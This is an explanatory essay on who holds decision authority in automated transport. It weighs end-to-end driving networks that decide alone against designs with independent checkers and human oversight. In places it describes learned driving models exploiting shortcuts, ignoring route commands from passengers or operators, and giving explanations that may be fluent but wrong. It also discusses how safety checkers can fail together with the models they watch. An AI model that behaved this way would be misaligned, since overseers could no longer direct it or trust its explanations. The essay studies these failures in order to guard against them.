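# Human decision authority in AI-driven transport: can one AI component decide alone, or are checks and balances needed?

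## What decision authority means in a transport system

Decision authority is the power to make a choice take effect, including the power to veto or reverse another person's or machine's choice. In transport, people used to hold nearly all of this authority. A driver decided when to overtake, a dispatcher decided which train went first, and machines carried out those choices. Learned models now make some of these choices themselves, most visibly in driverless taxis. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) repeats the US Department of Transportation's definition of "highly automated transportation systems" as systems that pursue their goals in ways "beyond the understanding, predictability, or possibly even intervention of highly trained operators".

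A driverless taxi on a two-lane street comes up behind a stopped delivery van and can pass it only by crossing the centre line. At least six parties could decide whether the taxi waits or pulls out. The driving model picks a path in a fraction of a second. A checker, a separate component that can block or replace the decision of the component it watches, may reject that path and brake. If the taxi stays put, a remote assistant may look through its cameras and tell it to go round. The fleet operator, the company that runs the taxis, could have kept its cars off the street that morning. A police officer beside the van may wave the taxi on or order it to stay. The regulator decided long before whether this type of car may drive here at all. The passenger may also have a stop button.

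Several of these powers exist at once, and they can collide. To see where, it helps to take the machine apart first.

### Functions, components and people

Yu and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the Department of Transportation together with NASA, define an AI function narrowly, as a mathematical function that AI provides for a task such as classification. A broader definition is more useful for questions of authority, covering any task that a learned model performs, such as recognising the van or choosing a path round it. An AI component is the software or hardware that carries out the function. An AI-enabled system combines such components with sensors, actuators and ordinary software to do something complex. Examples are an AI-based traffic management system and a car with an automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, within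 stated limits, without a human driver.

A component's authority depends on where it sits in the system. The same van-recognising classifier would have far more authority in a car where its output alone determines the path than in one where radar must confirm that output before the car acts on it.

Yu and colleagues sort AI components into three roles according to what depends on them. In a supporting role, the AI does something unrelated to the trip, such as recommending music. In a functional role, it helps with the trip but does not affect safety, for example by predicting traffic so the car can choose a route. In a safety-critical role, such as detecting obstacles or recognising lanes, a failure can directly hurt people. Safety-critical components therefore need strict measures against failure, while a weaker model is acceptable in the other two roles.

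The boundaries between the roles are slightly blurred. Yu and colleagues note that a failure in a functional role can leave a vehicle stranded, which may itself be unsafe. The roles also rank components by the harm a failure could do, not by their power to act. For example, an obstacle detector that sounds a warning and one that applies the brakes both do safety-critical work, but only the one that brakes makes a decision.

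The same paper lists six roles for people. Developers design and deploy the system. Operators help run it, from the driver's seat or remotely, and maintainers look after it until the end of its life. Sustainers, including regulators, standards committees and infrastructure providers, keep it safe, ethical and usable. Consumers own the vehicles or ride in them. Bystanders take no active part but can affect what the system does, as a pedestrian affects a car or the pilot of a crewed aircraft affects a drone. One person can hold several roles at once.

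The police officer beside the van doesn't fit this list well. The officer neither runs nor maintains the taxi, so the closest match is "bystander", the role that pedestrians also have. Yet the law lets the officer give orders that a pedestrian cannot give. The six roles describe how people come into contact with a system but don't cover their legal power over it.

### The four stages of a decision

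Asking who decides is too coarse for most automated tasks, because a decision has parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model concerns automation in general and is older than today's learned driving systems, but it still applies to them because it describes what a task requires, whatever machine performs it.

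The taxi's cameras and other sensors gather the information. Analysis means working out that the van is parked rather than queuing, and that nothing is coming the other way. The next step is choosing whether to wait or pass, and the last is steering.

*J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, gives the example of a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car handled the stages of gathering information and carrying out the action, while the assistant redid the analysis and made the choice.

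The human got that choice only because the software did not classify the bag as harmless. If it had, the car would have driven on and nobody at the remote desk would have known. The same would happen if the software mistook a solid object for a harmless bag. A component that nominally only analyses can therefore hold a good deal of authority, because its output determines which cases reach a person.

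Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale for the stage of choosing an action. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests an action, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the top, it acts and ignores the human. Approval and veto are next to each other on this scale, but they can lead to different outcomes when the human is slow or distracted. If the remote assistant does not respond, the taxi stays behind the van under an approval rule but drives round it under a veto rule.

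### Advice, veto and command

Advice is information or a recommendation that the recipient can decline. A veto blocks a choice without supplying another. A command imposes one.

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by whether the human advises or commands. In remote assistance, the human supplies information or advice, such as a new path around roadworks, while the automated system does all the driving. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the system. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, likewise describes remote assistance in its best practice for operators as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). EU law draws a similar line in its regulation on fully automated vehicles, cited by the French transport ministry's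 directorate for infrastructure and mobility, DGITM (2024). Under that regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may carry out the tasks of an on-board operator when it is safe to do so, but may not drive.

These categories are harder to separate in practice. By definition, the remote assistant in the bag example only advises. But the car has stopped because it could not manage the situation, and it stays there until the advice arrives, so the advice is effectively decisive. How decisive it is depends on whether the driving system checks the suggested path against its own sensors and can reject it. If the system instead follows any path it receives, the human has given a command rather than advice, whatever their job title.

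When a veto blocks a vehicle's plan, the vehicle must still do something, which engineers call the fallback. For a car, the fallback usually ends in what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may halt in its lane or first move out of traffic. A checker that forbids the taxi to pass the van therefore in effect decides to leave it standing behind the van. This delays the taxi by a few minutes on a quiet street, but outside an ambulance station it could block ambulances and do more harm than a careful overtake would have.

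### Component, vehicle, fleet and network

The taxi's decision about the van is made at one of four levels that are useful to distinguish in a transport system. At the component level, one part produces one output, such as the label "stationary van". At the vehicle level, the whole car waits or passes. At the fleet level, a company makes decisions for many vehicles. SAE International's list of fleet functions includes dispatching cars, authorising each trip, arranging remote assistance and answering to the police and emergency services while the cars are in use. At the network level, a person or system coordinates the traffic of many companies and private users by setting signals, deciding the order of trains or spacing aircraft.

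Yu and colleagues point out that private firms build vehicles and private or public operators run them, each answerable for safety, whereas policymakers are collectively responsible for infrastructure and must weigh safety against efficiency and cost. A traffic authority trades some passengers' journey times against those of a whole district every day, but a company that tunes a driving model has no authority to make that trade-off for its passengers.

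At the network level, people still hold most of the authority, and AI mostly advises. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes how this works on railways and in air traffic. When a delay or a blocked track upsets the timetable, human operators reschedule and reroute the trains. Software such as the Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System supports them by monitoring traffic in real time and offering routing options. Most of this software relies on operations research, which uses mathematical planning methods that involve no learning. Interest in machine learning is growing, though, and researchers have tried learned rerouting in simulation. In air traffic, human controllers and planners are ultimately responsible for safety.

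There is also a practical reason to automate more of air traffic control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the main limit on an airspace's capacity is how much traffic its controllers can monitor, and that traffic is growing by a projected 2% a year. Some of the proposed tools are therefore for planning, up to seven days before the flights, when people have ample time to review the software's recommendations.

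The levels differ mainly in how much time they allow for a decision. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody can approve its steering commands one by one, while a planner with a week can approve many decisions. Today, machines roughly make the small, fast decisions and people make the large, slow ones, but this division is not inevitable. A fleet-wide instruction can take effect in seconds and reach every car at once, and some of the fast decisions inside a single car can kill people.

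### What the automation scales measure

Engineers and regulators usually describe automation by a number on a scale, with separate scales for cars, trains and aircraft. The current scale for cars is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, revised September 2026). Railways use the grades of automation (GoA) that the International Electrotechnical Commission set out for urban lines, and a train can reach the highest grade without any AI. For AI in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on two levels, one for AI that assists people and one for AI that takes decisions automatically under human oversight. A later EASA proposal added a third level, "advanced automation".

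| Place of the human | Cars (SAE levels) | Trains (grades of automation) | Aviation AI (EASA levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task or makes every decision | 0: no driving automation | GoA 0: driver runs the train on sight; GoA 1: driver runs it with automatic protection | 1: AI assists |
| Works with the machine and oversees it | 1: support for steering or speed; 2: support for both | GoA 2: train runs itself between stations, driver stays in the cab | 2: AI decides and acts, human can override |
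| Stands by | 3: human drives after an alert or an evident malfunction | GoA 3: no driver, but an attendant on board | no separate level |
| Remote or absent | 4: no human driving needed under defined conditions; 5: none needed wherever humans can drive | GoA 4: no staff needed on board | 3: human remote or not present |

The rows match only loosely because the scales measure different things, but they all describe who performs the task. A reader cannot tell from the level number who holds the veto, except in aviation, where Level 2 includes the ability to override.

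Level 4 cars differ in who has the power to stop or redirect them. Some have a driver's seat and let a passenger take over, though the passenger never has to, while others have no controls. One company may employ remote drivers who can overrule the car, and another may employ only assistants who advise it.

Even at the bottom of the scale, a machine can have some decision authority. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of its levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driving. A car classed as having no driving automation can therefore still brake when its driver has not. Trains have long had a stronger form of intervention. At GoA 1 a human does all the driving, but automatic train protection, which is conventional engineering and not AI, overrides the driver and stops the train if the driver passes a red signal.

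SAE International acknowledges limits to its scale. The levels describe the role a person is meant to have, regardless of what the person does, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver. Each level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change level during a trip. The document is a vocabulary rather than a safety standard, so a Level 4 label is no evidence that a car is safer than a Level 2 car or that anyone has checked its safety.

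### In the loop, on the loop, or ahead of it

Engineers often try to capture what the scales leave out by describing where the human stands relative to the "loop" of sensing and acting. A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. For example, the taxi waits behind the van until the remote assistant agrees to a path. A human on the loop watches while the machine acts and can step in. In this case, the taxi starts to pull out, and a supervisor who sees a cyclist can stop it. In the third arrangement, no person is involved at the moment of decision. The taxi's software determines whether to pass the van, within limits that someone set beforehand.

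Most driverless operation depends on limits set beforehand, an easily overlooked form of control. The main one is the operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only inside one military base, by day, at no more than 25 mph. Regulators also set limits. In June 2026 they approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, as China Daily reported in *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

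Such limits can lower either the probability or the severity of a hazard, which Yu and colleagues multiply to get its risk (R = P × S). Keeping a vehicle on a fixed, protected guideway simplifies the task and so lowers P. Giving the AI a smaller part, such as recognising objects but not planning the path, makes its failures less harmful and so lowers S. However, P is hard to estimate for a learned component, because many hazards come from inputs its training did not cover.

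People who set limits in advance also cannot be there to enforce them, so the automated driving system judges whether the car is still within those limits. According to SAE International, if fog rolls in or snow hides the lane markings, the system itself determines whether conditions have changed enough to call for the fallback.

Moving control ahead of the loop changes who holds it. The International Transport Forum (ITF), in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), observes that governments built separate regulatory systems for the people who operate vehicles and for the vehicles themselves, and that neither suits a vehicle that drives itself. A driving test assesses a person who will later make the decisions, but with a driverless car, much of the driver's discretion passes to the developer who trains the model and the authority that approves it. ITF still wants human oversight to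 be one of the foundations of regulation, which leaves open which of the three arrangements would count as oversight.

### Three questions and five views

Designers and regulators of such a system have to answer three questions. Which tasks should an AI function control, and at which of the four levels? May one AI component decide without an independent check? How much authority should operators, passengers, public bodies and bystanders keep?

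These questions have five competing answers. The answers differ partly on values, but also on facts: how much a driving record can prove, whether checks work when they are needed, and how well people supervise machines.

Some hold that a single end-to-end model, a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands or a planned path, can decide alone once it drives well enough. The most direct opponents of this view hold that every automated decision needs an independent check, because nobody can foresee all the ways a learned component will fail. Others want a human to make the final decision, because a person can understand a situation the designers never imagined and can answer for the outcome. Others would divide authority by task and level, often citing meaningful human control, the condition that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that its behaviour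 can be traced to a person who understands it. Finally, some argue that cities, emergency services and the public also need some authority over automated decisions, because they live with the results.

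## The view that one learned system can decide alone

On this view, a single neural network should choose the taxi's path round the stopped van, and the car should act on that choice without a check by any other component. Most of the argument for this view is based on how such a network learns.

### From a chain of modules to one network

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the chain of modules that engineers used for about twenty years. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go, planning software picks a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end model replaces the whole chain with one network. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software and dropped thousands of lines of hand-written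 code.

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each internal weight changed slightly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

In a chain of learned modules, each has its own loss. The perception loss compares detected objects with labels that people drew on the images, and the prediction loss compares the forecast with where the objects went. The planner may follow hand-written rules or learn from a third loss that compares its path with a human driver's. Each team can improve its module separately, and engineers can trace a bad manoeuvre to the module that caused it.

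End-to-end training puts one loss at the far end. The model sees a scene that a human once drove through, and the loss measures the gap between its steering and acceleration and the human's. Suppose the part of the network that does the perceiving has weights θ₁ and output z, the forecast is y and the driving action is a. The chain rule of calculus then gives the correction for the perception weights:

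∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂y × ∂y/∂z × ∂z/∂θ₁

From left to right, the formula traces a driving error L back from the action, through the forecast, to the weights that process the camera image. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, wrote, "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs." If any factor in the product is zero, no gradient reaches those weights. A hand-written if-then rule usually makes a factor zero, because a slight change in its input doesn't change its output. Designers who want joint training therefore have a reason to remove the rules between the camera image and the action.

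In the first stage of training, the model copies people. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that this produces a competent driver in ordinary traffic but a weak one in rare emergencies, which hardly appear in the data. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises on collected edge cases and simulated dangers, and is rewarded for wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer moments when a human would have to step in.

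End-to-end training does not require one undivided network. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. Waymo's own driving model has three parts, and error signals pass back through all of them during training. A reader can therefore accept the points above about gradients and still want something to check the result.

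### What a module boundary throws away

Suppose the delivery driver is standing behind the van, at the edge of the taxi's path. A traditional perception module outputs a record of a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, one metre to the right of the path, with a speed of zero. The record would be the same whether he was sorting parcels with his back to the road or had turned his head and leaned forward to step out. The planner receives only this record, so it can't treat the two cases differently and must slow down either for everyone standing near a kerb or for no one.

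Separate training cannot fix this because the label in the perception data also reads "pedestrian, here, not moving", so the perception loss is already zero. The human driver in the recorded example slowed for the leaning man and the model did not, and joint training adjusts the perception weights to reduce that error. After enough such examples, the network passes on whatever in the image distinguishes the two men. Understanding AI suggests that a learned description of a pedestrian might include the position of the head, arms and legs, even though no programmer specified it.

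An engineer could add a "posture" field to the record, but the next case would need a field for gaze, and the one after that a field for the trolley the person is about to pull. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, made the same point when he told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". The point is probably right, since Waymo is a competitor with strong commercial reasons to disagree.

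Information about uncertainty is also lost between perception and planning. If the perception module assigns a 60% probability to a dark patch being a shadow but passes on only the word "shadow", the planner cannot allow for the 40% chance that it is something else. This is part of what Elluswamy means when he calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined".

### Judgements that nobody can write down

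Elluswamy made that remark at a computer vision conference in October 2025, in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), the fullest public statement of Tesla's case. Elluswamy recalled that Tesla once preferred separate modules because they were easier to debug, but gave them up after finding that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car can brake for an obstacle early and gently or late and hard. Both may be safe, and the timing people prefer depends on the speed and the situation.

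His main example is a Tesla that comes to a large puddle on a two-way road. It can avoid the puddle only by entering the oncoming lane, much as the taxi can pass the van only by crossing the centre line. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the water and another to using the wrong side of the road, then adjust both for visibility, traffic and the size of the puddle. In Elluswamy's clip, the view ahead is long and nothing is coming, so the answer is obvious to any human. In other clips, the car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross, and backs up to go round some geese that aren't moving.

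He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, and argues that a model trained on human driving picks up human values. The examples do support the claim that these trade-offs are hard to capture in rules. Waymo's researchers seem to agree. *WOD-E2E* (2025), their dataset for testing end-to-end planners in rare situations, scores a planned path by how well it matches human raters' preferences rather than by its distance from one recorded path.

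The step from human driving to human values is weaker. People speed and tailgate, and Nebot and Berrio Perez note that imitation tends to reproduce human biases along with human skill. Developers correct for this by choosing which driving the model learns from and by writing the rewards for the second stage. A reward for "smoothness" or "safety margin" is a codified value, so the difficulty that Elluswamy describes remains, though it is smaller and less visible. Wayve, a London company that licenses an end-to-end driving model to carmakers, faces the same choice. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, has said that its data show where helpful assertiveness turns into aggression and that the company can "draw a clean line there". Perhaps it can, but Wayve would then be deciding how assertively a car may drive on other people's streets.

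### New cities and new cars

Kendall argues mainly from generalisation, the ability to handle what the training data did not contain. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he described a drive that morning past a worker who was unrolling something like a carpet on a pedestrian crossing but did not mean to step out. No list of scenarios would include that, and Kendall says a car meets something new on every trip and has to reason about it, which an engineer cannot have done beforehand. He told Fortune (2025) that "none of this is hand-programmed", referring to the car's speed and choice of lane.

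The same property should let one model move between places and vehicles. Kendall's example is Tokyo, where Wayve had never driven and also had to learn a new Nissan. Journalists were riding in the car four months after the first drive. Wayve trains one large base model on data from many countries, vehicles and sensor layouts, then adapts it to each customer's car. Kendall says the base model accounts for more than 99% of the cost and effort. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a set of Wayve slides, reports hands-off driving in 90 major cities in three months. Some of these cities, such as Varese in Italy, were not in the training data.

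A human supervised these trips, so they show how widely the model can drive, not how safely it would drive alone. Kendall says safety and comfort held up almost uniformly from country to country, but he acknowledges that navigation, road signs and local rules did not transfer. After moving from Britain to the United States, the model needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of Wayve's best performance. It needed less for Germany, though it had to unlearn the American practice of turning right at a red light.

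*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in planners that score many candidate paths and pick one. At intersections, the planners ignored more than 30% of commands to take a different route from the one the human expert had taken. These are research systems, not Wayve's or Tesla's, but a route command is one of the few ways a passenger or fleet operator can direct a driverless car, and a model that has learned what drivers usually do at a junction may not respond to it.

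### Rules, needless braking and results

The argument so far is that a learned system drives better than a programmed one. To justify letting it decide alone, supporters also have to explain why adding a checker would make its driving worse.

One argument for this view is that the checker's rules fail where it is most needed. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Shirouzu (Reuters, July 2026) that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. A rule against crossing the centre line would have stopped the Tesla at the puddle and would leave the taxi stuck behind the van. Each exception makes the rule harder to test, and with enough exceptions the checker becomes about as complicated as the model it checks. Kendall complains that hybrids of rules and learning often get "the worst of both worlds", or just add cost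 and complexity.

A checker can also do harm by stepping in when nothing is wrong. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists a hard braking manoeuvre among the direct hazards to passengers, and a car that stops for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. Tesla's network runs 36 times a second. The error rates that follow are invented for illustration. If a checker looked at every output and wrongly rejected one safe output in a million, it would brake needlessly about every eight hours. If the network chose something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 1,300 needless interventions for each useful one.

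That ratio alone doesn't settle whether the checker is worth having. Most needless braking hurts nobody, and the one useful intervention may save a life, so the checker is worthwhile if the average crash it prevents is more than 1,300 times as bad as the average false alarm. Designers can also reduce false alarms by making the checker wait for several rejections in a row, though it then responds more slowly. The argument works against a crude checker that brakes hard and often, but it is much weaker against a good one.

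The last argument is that results matter more than architecture, so if the cars crash less, it shouldn't matter how many components agreed. Tesla argues this way when it cites its record, such as the 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" reported by Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The principle is sound, but it also supports adding a checker if that improves the results. The mileage is too low to show that the cars crash less, since by Tesla's own benchmark the average US driver covers about 700,000 miles between major collisions.

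### What stays outside the network

Taken strictly, this view would mean that nothing outside the model could change its decision. Companies that operate this way are hard to find. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems. Waymo says such systems cannot meet its safety bar on their own. Yet Waabi advertises "multiple layers of redundancy" in its hardware and software.

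Tesla comes closest to letting one learned system decide alone. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (2026), an account of Elluswamy's June 2026 conference talk published by the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), describes a network with no hand-written rules. It takes in about two billion tokens, or units of input, covering 30 seconds of video, and outputs two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. Outside the network, two computers run in parallel and check each other, so that one can take over if the other fails. This protects against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same network, they will make the same mistake about a pedestrian and the comparison won't detect it.

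Tesla also relies on people to oversee the network. Its customers must supervise the software in their own cars. The robotaxis have had remote staff, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary on federal crash reports published in November, counts five interventions by them. A lawsuit covered in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) accuses the company of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. This is an allegation, but it would make little sense if the network worked without oversight. Passengers, however, are losing what control they had. *让人类交出方向盘*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that Tesla's two-seat Cybercab went into service in Austin in September 2026 with no steering wheel or pedals.

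Wayve's position is more qualified than its slogans. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that his company "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". The design must also be "functionally safe", which in the car industry means that faults in the electronics must not create unacceptable risks. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car's behaviour is safe enough. Shirouzu reports that Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Because the engine itself produces the map, this looks more like a safety function inside the system than an independent check on it. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but could find no details of what it does.

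Wayve has other safeguards around its driving model. It has advertised for an engineer to analyse hazards and handle "the integration of third party safety-critical systems", and another job advert describes its operational safety team as a "continuous check and balance" on the rest of the organisation. That team checks the company's plans rather than the car's individual driving decisions, which are still supervised by a person. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an independent engineer, was impressed by a ride through narrow German streets in a Wayve car, but the human driver remained legally responsible for watching and stepping in. The robotaxis Wayve plans with the carmaker Stellantis and the ride-hailing company Uber will have to operate without that driver.

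Tesla and Wayve hold that no hand-written rule should overrule the network's choice of path, but they accept backup hardware, operating limits and, for now, human involvement. Their position is therefore narrower than "one system decides alone".

### The black-box objection

Nissan plans to put Wayve's system into a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system is the "most advanced" but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". An engineer can't read a network's millions or billions of weights the way they would read a programmed rule, so there may be no line of code that explains why the car did something odd.

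A learned system can drive well for bad reasons. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) found that several leading research models, which were given a series of target points along the route, steered towards the nearest point whenever they drifted. When that point was close, this returned the car to the centre of its lane and looked like skilled recovery, but when it was far away, round a bend, the car cut the turn. A change to the network's design reduced the problem, but researchers first had to discover that the models were using this shortcut.

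qwagrox, in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a personal blog, gives an everyday version. A model may learn to brake for the brake lights of the car in front when the real reason to stop is the red signal beyond. It would then behave perfectly in a queue, and might drive through the red light when it arrived first. A safety case has to rule out such habits in advance. Dickmann, who has worked on safety cases himself, expects end-to-end systems to face their hardest questions there.

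Elluswamy replies that engineers can check what an end-to-end network perceives by prompting it to predict which space around the car is occupied, where the other road users are, what colour the lights are and where the road ends. These predictions are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If they omit a cyclist, something is wrong, but even when they include her, the steering may still not account for her, because the predictions are side outputs and the car does not drive by them. Elluswamy himself calls the control actions "the only thing that actually matters in the car" and treats everything else as auxiliary. His claim that the side outputs give "some guarantees" of safety is therefore too strong. Waabi goes further and calls its system "fully interpretable".

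Simulation is the better reply because it tests what the car does without requiring anyone to interpret the system's internal workings. Tesla trained a second network to generate the video that all eight cameras would record after any given steering or braking command. Engineers can use it to replay an old failure with new software. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the earlier version passed too close to a pedestrian, while the newer one starts moving over as soon as the person appears. Engineers can also take an uneventful recording and make another car cut in. These tests should reveal a shortcut like the one Jaeger found, provided somebody thinks of a test that triggers it.

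The simulator is the weak point because it is also a learned model, trained on data from the same fleet. An event missing from the driving model's training data is probably missing from the simulator's too. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Kendall accepts the saying that anyone with a perfect simulator has already solved self-driving, and lists measurement among the problems that still need research. Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest of the three technical problems he describes.

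Some learned systems also use language. Wayve built a model called LINGO that drives and answers questions about its driving, and Kendall imagines regulators questioning it directly. In Tesla's June 2026 demonstration, the car reaches a closed road and works through a series of questions. Its answers are that it cannot go straight on, because there are barriers and a detour sign, and that it should turn left rather than right, because the sign points left.

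The value of the model's explanation depends on when it is written. If the model writes out its reasoning before acting, the text may be part of what causes the action. If it explains afterwards, the explanation is just another output, which can be fluent and wrong. Tesla's model can reason first only when there is time. Elluswamy says that reasoning about everything would make the car too slow, so it usually goes straight from video to controls. Split-second decisions are therefore the least likely to come with genuine reasons. Engineers could test an explanation by editing the simulated scene. For example, if the car still turns left after they remove the detour sign, the sign was not the reason.

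Kendall also argues that nobody should expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's behaviour to a single line of code. That is fair, and it applies to people too, since an examiner passes a learner driver without knowing how her brain produces her driving. But while a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver, a habit that engineers overlook in one version of driving software can turn up in every car that installs it. Tesla has about 1.3 million cars on the road that can run its supervised software.

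## The view that every automated decision needs an independent check

Supporters of an independent check expect driving models to learn some bad behaviors and doubt that anyone can find all of them in advance. They want each car to carry a second component that blocks dangerous actions, whatever their cause. On this view, no human has to approve the taxi's path round the delivery van, but a component other than the model that chose the path must be able to stop the taxi from following it.

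Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued for independent checks to Axios by comparing cars with chatbots. He said that even the best models "still hallucinate". A chatbot user can ask again after a mistake, but by then a car has already acted on it.

### The doer and the checker

Engineers often call the two components the doer and the checker. Many times during a trip, the doer proposes a path and the checker tests it against limits that engineers set beforehand, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. If the path is within the limits, it goes to the steering and brakes; otherwise, the checker vetoes it and the fallback takes over. When the taxi is stopped behind the van, for example, the doer might propose pulling out while a motorcycle is coming the other way. The checker would veto the path because the gap is too short, and the taxi would stay where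 it was.

The Simplex architecture is an early general form of this design. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A baseline controller follows simple rules that engineers can verify, but may be slow or uncomfortable. A decision module switches between them based on the vehicle's state.

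The hard part is choosing when to switch. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that the designer first defines a safe region, which is the set of states the vehicle may be in and excludes collisions. Inside it is a smaller recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The switch happens at the edge of the recovery region because switching at the edge of the safe region would be too late. A car one metre from the van at 50 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the collision.

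Airliners already use a similar arrangement. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller that performs well in many conditions, and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Jackson and colleagues, the second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design.

An independent check is attractive for AI because nobody has to prove the neural network safe. The proof has to cover only the parts that safety depends on, which computer scientists call the trusted base. Keeping that base small matters because proofs about software take so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A large driving network may be impossible to verify with any amount of work.

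Designers can easily lose this advantage. Suppose the checker brakes too often, and the engineers respond by letting the doer mark certain manoeuvres as safe. A faulty doer can then mark a dangerous one as safe, so safety depends on the network again. Safety also depends on the network for any danger the checker doesn't cover. If the checker tests the distance to vehicles but not the colour of traffic lights, the doer alone decides whether the car runs a red light.

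A system can respond to a veto without braking hard. *Mosaic* (2026) presents a research system that combines a rule-based planner with a learned one. Each planner originally had its own emergency brake, which worked only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and only if the planner predicted an at-fault collision within two seconds. *Mosaic* replaces both brakes with one shared verifier that works at every speed. When the verifier rejects a command, the system tries the next-best option, so a false alarm may only lead to a slightly worse path. This partly answers the complaint about needless braking. The verifier is crude, though. It assumes that everyone will keep moving at their present speed, so it would predict that the delivery driver who is leaning forward to step out will stay still.

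### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo provides the most prominent commercial example. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that monitors every trajectory (a path with a time attached to each point) the driving model proposes. The layer tests each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls using this layer "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless service safely.

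Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes the design in more detail. The parts of the driving model pass each other learned descriptions of the scene, which help the car drive well. The model also produces a compact list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which gives the validation layer something definite to check. This is a good answer to the complaint that module boundaries throw information away, because the driving model can still use the posture of the man behind the van even though the checker can't.

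Unlike the baseline controller in Simplex, Waymo's validation layer is learned. Waymo describes it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker can probably handle more situations than a few fixed rules, but it brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because engineers can't interpret its weights either. Waymo also doesn't say what the car does after a veto.

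It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In Waymo's earlier account, one component, the World Decoder, generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them. A separate layer checks the trajectories, but at least some of its information may come from the network that produced them, so the two might fail together.

Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry and its regulators to adopt favour a company with a long head start. That doesn't make the engineering argument wrong, but driving 200 million miles with a validation layer can't show how the same cars would have performed without one. Waymo also hasn't published how often the layer intervenes or how often those interventions are correct.

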